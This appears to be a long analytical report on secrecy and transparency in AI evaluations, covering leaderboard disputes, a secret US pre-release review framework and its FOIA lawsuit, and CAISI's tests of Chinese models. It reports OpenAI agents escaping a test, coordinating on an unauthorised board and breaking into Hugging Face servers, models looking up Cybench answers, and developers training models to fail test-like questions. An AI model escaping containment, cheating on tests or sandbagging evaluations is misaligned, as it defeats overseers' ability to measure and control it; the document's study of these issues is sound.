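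To test whether the data are useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and the same total amount of training. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, rising to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly, which suggests that the models had adapted to the Arena's kind of question without becoming better overall.

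LMArena fairly objects that the 112% does not apply to the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. The general effect is still plausible, since ArenaHard's rankings closely match the Arena's and 7.3% of the Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The experiment shows that a company could gain from the data, but does not show whether any company did.

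LMArena also disputed the paper's figures, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because visitors prefer good answers.

Chatbot Arena's operators also denied favouring large companies. They said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy they had published in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025. Academic labs may still not have known that they could test models before release.

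LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. This deals with score inflation from luck, but not with the advantage of having more attempts. Singh and colleagues wanted to limit that advantage by allowing perhaps three variants at a time and publishing every score. LMArena's policy is to publish results only for models that the public can use.

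### Would releasing the weights have helped?

Most of the complaints in these two disputes were about something other than weights.

| Complaint | What outsiders lacked | Would weights have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could see FrontierMath problems that its rivals could not | Test items | No |
| OpenAI might have trained o3 on them | Training data | Partly. Epoch could have looked for memorised solutions |
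| o3 scored 25% and then 10% | The early model, the harness and the computing settings | Partly. API access to the early model would have done as much for Epoch |
| Meta's Arena score came from a different Maverick | The version that Meta had tested | Yes, but only the weights of that version |
| Companies published the best of many scores | The other scores | No. Outsiders would have had to collect votes on every variant again |
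| A few companies received most of the prompts | User data | No |

On the last complaint, releasing weights can put a developer at a disadvantage. If another company hosts the model for the Arena, the prompts go to that company. Singh and colleagues report that the developer can often get only public data, or has to ask the Arena for 20% of the contests involving its own model. A developer that keeps its weights private and runs the model itself receives all the prompts.

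## Government safety tests: secret tasks and secret criteria

Government tests can affect when a developer releases a model and who gets to use it first, whereas the disputes over FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena were about rankings. Governments also have a reason for secrecy that leaderboards lack, because publishing a realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon might itself help someone build one.

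A safety evaluator, whether a government office or a company, can withhold five different things.

| Withheld | What secrecy can protect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and their reference answers | Hazardous details, and the test's value for later models | Outsiders can't find mistakes in the tasks or the answer key |
| Methods, such as the harness, the tools and the number of attempts | Tricks for getting dangerous behaviour out of a model | A low score could mean a weak model or a weak test |
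| Pass criteria | The evaluator's freedom to change its mind, and some protection against developers who aim just below the limit | Nobody can check whether the evaluator treated two developers alike |
| Results | Trade secrets, and weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed | Users and other researchers don't learn of a danger |
| Identities of evaluators and participants | Staff and partners who might become targets, and companies' customer lists | Incompetence, favouritism and conflicts of interest are harder to detect |

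An evaluator can keep its tasks secret and publish its criteria, or do the reverse. Suppose a government laboratory has its own 200 chemistry problems, all with hazardous content. Without publishing any of them, it could report that a new model with its safeguards switched off solved 62% in one attempt each, that professional chemists solve 65%, and that a score of 70% would have delayed the release. It could instead publish 40 sample problems and keep the score that would have delayed the release secret.

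The five are not fully independent, though. Readers can't do much with a result if they know nothing about the methods. A very detailed description of the methods can also reveal the tasks, since a list of the laboratory equipment a test simulates narrows down what the test is about.

### The hazard argument for secret tasks

To test whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous biological agent, evaluators write tasks about the stages where real attempts are likely to fail, because a model can do well in a general biology exam and still be little use to someone stuck in a laboratory. Specialists write and check the answers, so the finished test is a short guide to the main obstacles and how to overcome them. Even without the answers, the tasks show which stages the specialists consider important.

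Contamination is also more serious here than in an ordinary benchmark, where it only inflates the score. A model that memorises the answers to a test of weapons knowledge has gained some of the knowledge that worried the evaluators, and can pass it on to users.

The same reasoning applies to cybersecurity, but some of the hazard there is temporary, unlike the hazard from biological knowledge. A simulated company network built around a particular software flaw is dangerous to publish while real companies have the same flaw. Once they have fixed it, the evaluator can release much more.

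The argument supports withholding tasks, answers and the transcripts of successful attempts. It gives little reason to hide the number of tasks, how well human experts did, or who ran the test. The public ProtocolQA questions and McCaslin and colleagues' request for a sample item suggest that some tasks may also be safe to publish.

The evaluator decides what counts as hazardous, so outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a task because the task was dangerous or because it was badly written.

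### What is known of the US framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework within 60 days. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a non-profit suing for the records, notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The benchmarking process determines which AI systems are "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the National Security Agency administers the benchmarks. Under the voluntary framework, developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before release, and certain "trusted partners" also get the model early.

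The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the finished version with invited companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details.

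Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

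The framework excludes open-weight models, although developers can't recall them if the government finds a problem after release. A declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) cites an article by Mark MacCarthy arguing that the review should cover these models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering this.

These accounts describe how the government handles a model during the review, but they contain nothing about the tasks and little about the methods. The order classifies the threshold that determines which models the government reviews, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". It isn't publicly known whether the framework also sets a threshold for test results that would lead officials to object to a release, or what happens to a model that does badly.

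The government had restricted models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive relied on export-control powers that, according to Protect Democracy, the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The department then let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but did not name them or disclose its criteria for choosing them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) adds that, at about the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted.

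### The White House's reasons and its critics

The White House has said little about why it is keeping the framework private. One official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that a request for the reasons got no reply. Mitchell mentions two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document will keep changing as the technology develops.

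The second defence is weak, because agencies regularly publish rules and amend them later. National security could justify hiding some passages, such as those on how developers must protect a model from theft, but the case for hiding the procedure for submitting a model is weaker.

Critics on the left and right have made much the same point. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. In a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government may have to withhold some portions. The signatories include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

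The letter's main economic objection is that rules shared only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". If the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in title, "licensing" is too strong, but companies might not feel free to decline after seeing the government suspend Anthropic's models in June.

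Londoño's (2026) *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the fullest case against secrecy. Londoño argues that evaluations exist to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that people can't rely on that opinion unless they know who the evaluators are, what they tested and what they found. Secrecy would also lead some people to suspect favouritism when the government clears a model, or a political grudge when it blocks one. Londoño would publish the definitions and criteria and withhold only information that could help someone carry out an attack.

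A secret review can make users safer without their ever hearing about it, because government testers might find a serious flaw that the developer then fixes. But outsiders can't tell whether this happens, so the review can't reassure them even when it works.

### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of the law's exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the companies involved. It made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created.

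The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies and asked the court to order them to hand over the records by the end of the month. The group argued that new models were going through the review every few weeks, so records released after that would come too late to affect decisions about them.

In its complaint, the group says it does not want classified information, and it leaves out the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. The suit concerns the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, so it doesn't challenge the hazard argument.

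The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the first 20, which officials had almost entirely blacked out. Marcus could learn little from the release except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions.

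The cyber director's office sent the main reply on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index, which lists each withheld record and the exemptions claimed for it.

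| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and the letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 covers secrecy required by another law, and the government relies on a 2015 act on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

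Some of these claims fit the framework poorly. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified records, but the order did not classify the framework, and in August a White House official seemed to treat it as unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, or the framework may quote classified material such as the threshold. If it only quotes such material, one would expect the agencies to black out those passages and release the rest, but the letter says they can't reasonably separate anything for release. A seven-page document is also too short to contain a large set of test tasks.

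Exemption 5 has a similar problem. It protects internal deliberations, so it suits a draft order from May better than a framework that the White House had announced as complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". However, Exemption 5 also protects presidential communications, and this broader protection can cover final documents.

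The 28 messages concern the identities of trusted partners rather than tests. The government says it drew up the list of partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. That is a plausible commercial reason for secrecy, and thieves could also target an organisation known to have early access to a powerful model. But a company whose rival got the model a month early would want to know why. The dates also suggest that officials were approving partners for at least five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the process.

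Outsiders learned a few facts from the index, such as the framework's title, date and length. No entry in it is described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for both programmes. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

### Results that the government no longer publishes

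The Commerce Department's small centre for testing advanced AI, long known as CAISI, used to publish some of its findings, including evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

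The evidence that publication stopped is stronger than the evidence that anyone ordered it to stop. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), added that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

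When a less independent evaluator does not publish its results, readers cannot tell whether the government's decision on a model was based on testing or politics. If the centre published its findings, readers could check whether the decision matched them.

The department still announces some tests. In July its standards institute, NIST, introduced an AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will grade models in selected areas on "exclusive data". Developers presumably won't see the test items in advance, but they know that the test exists and who runs it.

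Private organisations have shown that evaluators can publish detailed findings even about a real attack. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had happened, why its safeguards had failed and what it planned to change. METR and Redwood Research, independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, the two groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the activity of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

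The comparison with a government test isn't exact, because the attack was already public, so OpenAI had less to lose by explaining it, and because an account of an incident involves no pass criteria. Still, these reports gave readers the methods, findings and investigators' names within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that people now working to prevent a repeat can't find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with the fixes they are developing.

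### Publishing the criteria without the tasks

One critic, Londoño, wants the government to publish its pass criteria, while another, Protect Democracy, does not challenge the classified threshold in its suit. Whether a government can safely publish its criteria depends partly on how it words them. It could publish "A score of 70% or more on our chemistry test delays the release" without revealing the test problems, but "Any model that completes these eight laboratory steps delays the release" would list the tasks themselves.

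A government can usually avoid secret criteria by describing the level of ability that concerns it. For instance, it could say that it will object to any model that lets an amateur do the work of a trained specialist. It could keep the corresponding test score secret, but publish the date it set that score and say what happens to a model that exceeds it. Readers would then know what the test was for, but would have to trust the evaluator that the score corresponds to that level of ability.

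The main objection is that developers who know the threshold will train their models to it. On a test of dangerous abilities they want a low score, and they have several ways to get one:

- They can remove hazardous knowledge from the model. If they remove it thoroughly, the threshold has done its job. If they know which topics the test covers, though, they may remove only those.
- They can train the model to refuse or fail questions that look like test questions, while it remains able to help a determined user. Evaluators can look for this by switching off the safeguards or training the model further before they test it.
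- They can submit several versions and release whichever one passes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 72% and the limit is 70%. On 200 randomly chosen problems, it has about a 24% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. If the developer submits three equally capable versions and the evaluator uses fresh problems each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%.

Keeping the threshold secret does little to stop a developer from removing only the tested topics, training the model to fail test questions, or submitting several versions. The first two depend more on knowing the tasks than on knowing the threshold. The third works even if the evaluator reveals only whether each version passed, but the evaluator can prevent it by limiting the number of attempts or by counting the highest score among the versions.

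Knowing the limit does help a developer decide when to stop. A company whose model scores 75% would know that it has to lower the score by just over five points, and might do no more than that. But the US government already shares its coverage threshold with developers where it sees fit, and only developers could train a model to score just below it. Keeping the threshold from everyone else therefore can't prevent this kind of gaming. It could still keep the threshold from foreign governments and criminals, who might learn from it which abilities worry American officials most.

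Publishing both the criteria and the results would also make gaming easier to spot, because only the evaluators can see suspicious patterns when both are secret. If four companies in a row submitted models that scored 68% or 69% against a limit of 70%, outside researchers would notice and ask for a new test.

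## Withholding the procedure compared with withholding the model

In 2025 and 2026, the US government testing centre CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models. People who disputed the results could download most of the models but could not see all of the tests. Critics of a closed model can often see the test but not inspect the model. Which restriction is worse depends on whether critics want to check a published score or study the model independently.

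### Three premises

The case that a hidden procedure damages a published score more than a hidden model does rests on three premises:

1. A score describes a model under a particular procedure.
2. If the procedure is public, people can criticise it and run it on other models, even if the model behind the score is closed.
3. If the procedure is hidden, readers can't tell what the score measures, even if they have the weights.

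The disputes over LLaMA and Grok 3 showed how much scores depend on the procedure, and the prompt alone can change them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight Chinese model scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of competition mathematics. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. If the leading American models did not need the prompt, this drop would put GLM-5.2 clearly behind them instead of level with them.

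Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accounted for this dependence in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, by recording each benchmark result with its dataset version and test conditions. Where a study left these out, they kept only a weaker, qualitative version of its claim.

In the formula S = f(M, T, C, s), an unknown model leaves as much open as an unknown test, so this premise doesn't show that the procedure matters more than the model. The difference comes from what readers already know. They read a score to learn about a model, and even a closed model usually has users and scores on other tests, while a private test may have nothing but a name. Similarly, people learn something about a sealed parcel from hearing that it weighs three kilograms, but not from hearing that it scored three on a secret scale, even if they are holding the parcel. The advantage disappears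 if nobody outside the company has used the closed model.

A public procedure also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A harness built for one company's model can reduce the performance of another's, and later models may have trained on the test items. Publishing the procedure does make it easier to criticize, since a person can often find a fault by reading the test.

Evaluators can hide part of a procedure and describe the rest, so readers may still have some idea what a score measures. If a private test comes with a description and the scores of several familiar models, readers know roughly what it covers and how hard it is, but they can't tell whether the questions are sound.

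### A score of 70% with different kinds of access

Suppose the chemistry developer reports that its next model scored 70% on 200 problems. It publishes the problems, the code and the settings but gives nobody access to the model. A reader runs the test on a rival's model and gets 60%. The margin of error on the difference is just over nine points, so the 10-point gap is probably real, provided the developer reported its run honestly. The reader can inspect the answer key but can't check the 70%, which might be the best of several runs.

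Suppose instead that the developer releases the weights and hides the procedure. The reader writes 200 new chemistry problems, and the model scores 58%. The 12-point gap is too large to be chance. However, the reader cannot tell whether the new problems are harder or the developer allowed more attempts, used a lenient grader or trained the model on the test problems.

The reader now has an independent measurement, and anyone can inspect the problems if the reader publishes them. If the rival's model scores 72% on them, the reader has good reason to choose it for this kind of chemistry, regardless of what the developer's 70% measured.

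API access to the developer's model gives the reader most of the same benefits. If the procedure is public, the reader can rerun the test and check whether the score is near 70%, subject to the usual problems of changing versions, hidden components and missing information. The reader can still run the new problems through the API if the procedure is hidden, and will get about 58%, but the same gap remains unexplained.

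| Access to the model | Procedure public | Procedure hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | The rival gets 60% on the same test. The reader has to trust the 70%. | The reader has only the 70%. |
| API | The reader can rerun the test and check the 70%. | The reader's own test gives 58%. The gap is unexplained. |
| Weights | The reader can rerun it for as long as someone keeps a copy, and study the internals. | The reader's own test gives 58%, and the reader can study the internals. The gap is unexplained. |

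More access to the model never explains the gap in the right-hand column, so the argument holds for the published score. It does not hold for knowledge of the model, because a reader with the weights but no procedure can learn far more about the model than a reader with the procedure but no access. A developer that wants outsiders to check its score can publish the test and offer API access without releasing the weights.

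### The prime numbers in the GPT-4 study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's API. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the original result, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

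In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the correct answer to all 500 questions was yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. In most cases neither version had done the arithmetic. The published responses showed the March version listing the numbers it should divide by and then giving an answer without dividing.

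Chen and colleagues revised the test, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version still labelled almost every number composite, which is correct half the time on a balanced test. It also did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to four.

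Even the 84.0% is weak evidence that the March version could recognise primes. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. GPT-4 may not have followed this rule, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning mostly sound on eight numbers they checked by hand. But the test can't distinguish such a rule from real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

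The critics did not need GPT-4's weights. Chen and colleagues had released their prompts, code and the models' responses, and the critics thanked them for making the experiments easy to reproduce. If Chen and colleagues had reported only that accuracy at recognising primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a score so far below 50% on yes-or-no questions would have looked odd, but readers could not have told whether the test was one-sided or the model had started giving the opposite of the right answer.

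The published procedure was not quite enough to run the composites. The critics also needed API access to both versions, which OpenAI maintained for only a few months. Nobody outside OpenAI could establish why the behaviour had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that OpenAI might have further trained one version on more questions about primes and the other on more about composites. With both sets of weights, researchers could have looked for the change directly, or trained the June version a little to see whether it could still reason through the problem.

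The two sides agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. The change was not confined to primes. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers" in an interval also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%. But the critics rejected the inference that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later used the case in a talk to illustrate how hard it is to know whether a test measures the model or the prompt.

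### Private tests of downloadable models

In CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, the model weights were publicly available, but outsiders could not inspect some of the tests. Which tests were withheld varied from one evaluation to the next.

| Models tested | Public tests | Tests that were not public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Some of the 19 benchmarks | Benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other agencies |
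| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | All eight capability tests, such as Cybench and GPQA | None of the capability tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Seven capability tests | PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2 |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Eight capability tests | PortBench, a test of agent hijacking, and two sets of harmful requests |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute) | ExploitBench | Apparently The Last Ones, a simulated company network |

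The September 2025 evaluation had the most political weight. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

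Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece, partly because it used "secret benchmarks" that nobody could reproduce. Hartford makes open models with the safeguards removed and so has an interest in the dispute, but his complaint about reproduction is fair for the private tests. He also wrote, wrongly, that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. One of the four American models it tested was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

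CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. To rule out a faulty set-up, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Comparing V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it matched in DeepSeek's results, shows why the estimates differ.

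| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six public tests (coding, science and mathematics) | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, public) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (coding, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced V4's low overall rating to the last three tests. CAISI had run V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score from that. It had also calculated ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the official leaderboard. They could criticize both choices because CAISI had disclosed them, but they could say nothing about PortBench except that it was private.

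They also objected to CAISI's simple agent harness, which may hold back models trained to work in tools such as Claude Code. They noted that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way, had put the gap at three to seven months since early 2025. Epoch AI gives an average of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones.

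CAISI's overall rating comes from a statistical model borrowed from exam research, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points means that the odds of solving a given task differ by a factor of three. Opus 4.6 averaged about 94% on the three mathematics tests, so a threefold difference in odds would put V4 at about 83%, but V4 averaged 96%. A single number for ability therefore fits these two models poorly, and the estimated lag depends heavily on which tests CAISI included.

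CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and the tests within each subject equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench was one of two coding tests. If these weights applied to the nine tests that V4 took, these two non-public tests accounted for 30% of its rating. Outsiders could download V4 and rerun the seven tests that made up the other 70%, but they had to trust CAISI's results on the two non-public tests.

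The secrecy of the tests probably doesn't explain most of the gap. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the public cybersecurity test and by 16 and 17 points on the two non-public tests. All three were hard for both models, whereas both scored 90% or more on four of the six other tests, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them after seeing V4 do badly on them. However, V4's cybersecurity score was an estimate, and readers can't check PortBench for the kinds of errors OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

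In July, CAISI used PortBench to challenge Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and noted that GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, so anyone who doubted PortBench could find support for CAISI's view in a test they could run themselves.

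That report labelled every benchmark as public or private. For PortBench it also gave the task (rewriting a command-line program in another language), the scoring rule, the token budget and the standard errors. This is much more information than a score alone, and a developer could not train directly on any of it.

### What outsiders can do with the model itself

Someone with access to a model can ignore a disputed evaluation and write a better one. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) examined the same issue for the testing company Vals AI by asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. He also varied what the models were told about the user, and tested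 them with and without an agent harness.

Ozerov concluded that the truth was "more complicated" than the common view that Chinese models firmly take the government's side. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation. He tested newer models than CAISI had, so his results don't show that CAISI was wrong. But a company choosing a model in October 2026 would learn more from his results than from seeing CAISI's year-old questions. Ozerov also published his definition of a "pro-China lean", which counts responses that portray the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so readers can object to that standard.

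This is a strong objection to treating the procedure as more important, but it has limits. Asking questions takes only API access, so the objection doesn't favour releasing weights in particular. Someone also has to do the testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies, several of which release many of their weights. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Outsiders are unlikely to have filled all these gaps. And if every outsider writes a different test, their results are hard to compare.

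Other tests require a copy of the model's weights. Hartford urged readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers and watch whether the software sent any data over the network. This is a good check for the spying that some people feared, and no published benchmark could replace it. But it would not show whether an agent built on the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, which was one of CAISI's main concerns.

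Outsiders also need weights to find out what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact and warned that people who host the model themselves can remove them. The results therefore show only how easily a user could misuse the model through prompting. A researcher with the weights can remove the refusals and test the model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists testing this kind of realistic attack among the benefits of open weights, along with research on a model's internals.

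Even government evaluators can do less testing without a copy of a model's weights. When UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The evaluators ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cybersecurity ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. Import AI (2026) quotes UK AISI's plan to run further tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

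A good track record can partly make up for a hidden procedure. If outsiders rerun CAISI's public tests and get the same scores, they have reason to believe that CAISI also ran PortBench competently and reported the result honestly. But this evidence is limited. If outsiders check 20 of an evaluator's past scores and find them all accurate, the true share of inaccurate scores could still be as high as about 14%. The checks also cover only how well the evaluator runs tests, not whether it writes good questions of its own.

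This kind of trust also depends on the people and incentives behind the work staying the same. An evaluator whose minister celebrates its findings as a national victory may come under pressure to produce more of them. CAISI can't add to its record now that it has stopped publishing.

### Misuse, gaming and mistakes that cannot be undone

The choice between releasing weights and publishing a procedure has consequences beyond the score.

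| | Weights public, procedure hidden | Procedure public, model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Readers depend on the evaluator's description | Readers can see what the test measures |
| Finding errors | Outsiders can find faults in the model, but not in the test items or grader | Outsiders can find faults in the test, but need transcripts or an API to find faults in the run |
| Comparing models | Outsiders have to use a different test | Outsiders can use the same test on any model they can query |
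| Misuse | Anyone with enough hardware can remove the safeguards | Little added risk, unless the test items are hazardous |
| Gaming | The evaluator can pick a flattering test without outsiders noticing | Developers can train on the test |
| Undoing a mistake | Nobody can recall the weights | Nobody can recall the test items, but the evaluator can write new ones |

The risk of misuse is the main reason for a developer to withhold its weights. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, and for Z.ai, which profits from the popularity of its open-weight models. They nevertheless accept that people can remove a released model's safeguards and share the altered version, and that the developer can't see this happening. They think the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models need so much hardware.

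In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result overstates the threat to a well-protected company, but smaller organisations may be no better defended than the simulation. Publishing 200 ordinary chemistry problems carries no risk comparable to that of releasing a model with this capability.

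Gaming is the main drawback of publishing a procedure, and contamination is only one form of it. When CAISI read transcripts from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up an answer or walkthrough online in three cases and o3 had in one. People had posted the solutions because the challenges were public.

Hiding the procedure still allows gaming, because it gives the evaluator more freedom to choose which results to report. DeepSeek reported tests on which V4 matched the American models and left out several on which it did not. Outsiders noticed because they knew about the omitted tests. If a developer reports results only from its own private tests, outsiders can't tell how many others it ran.

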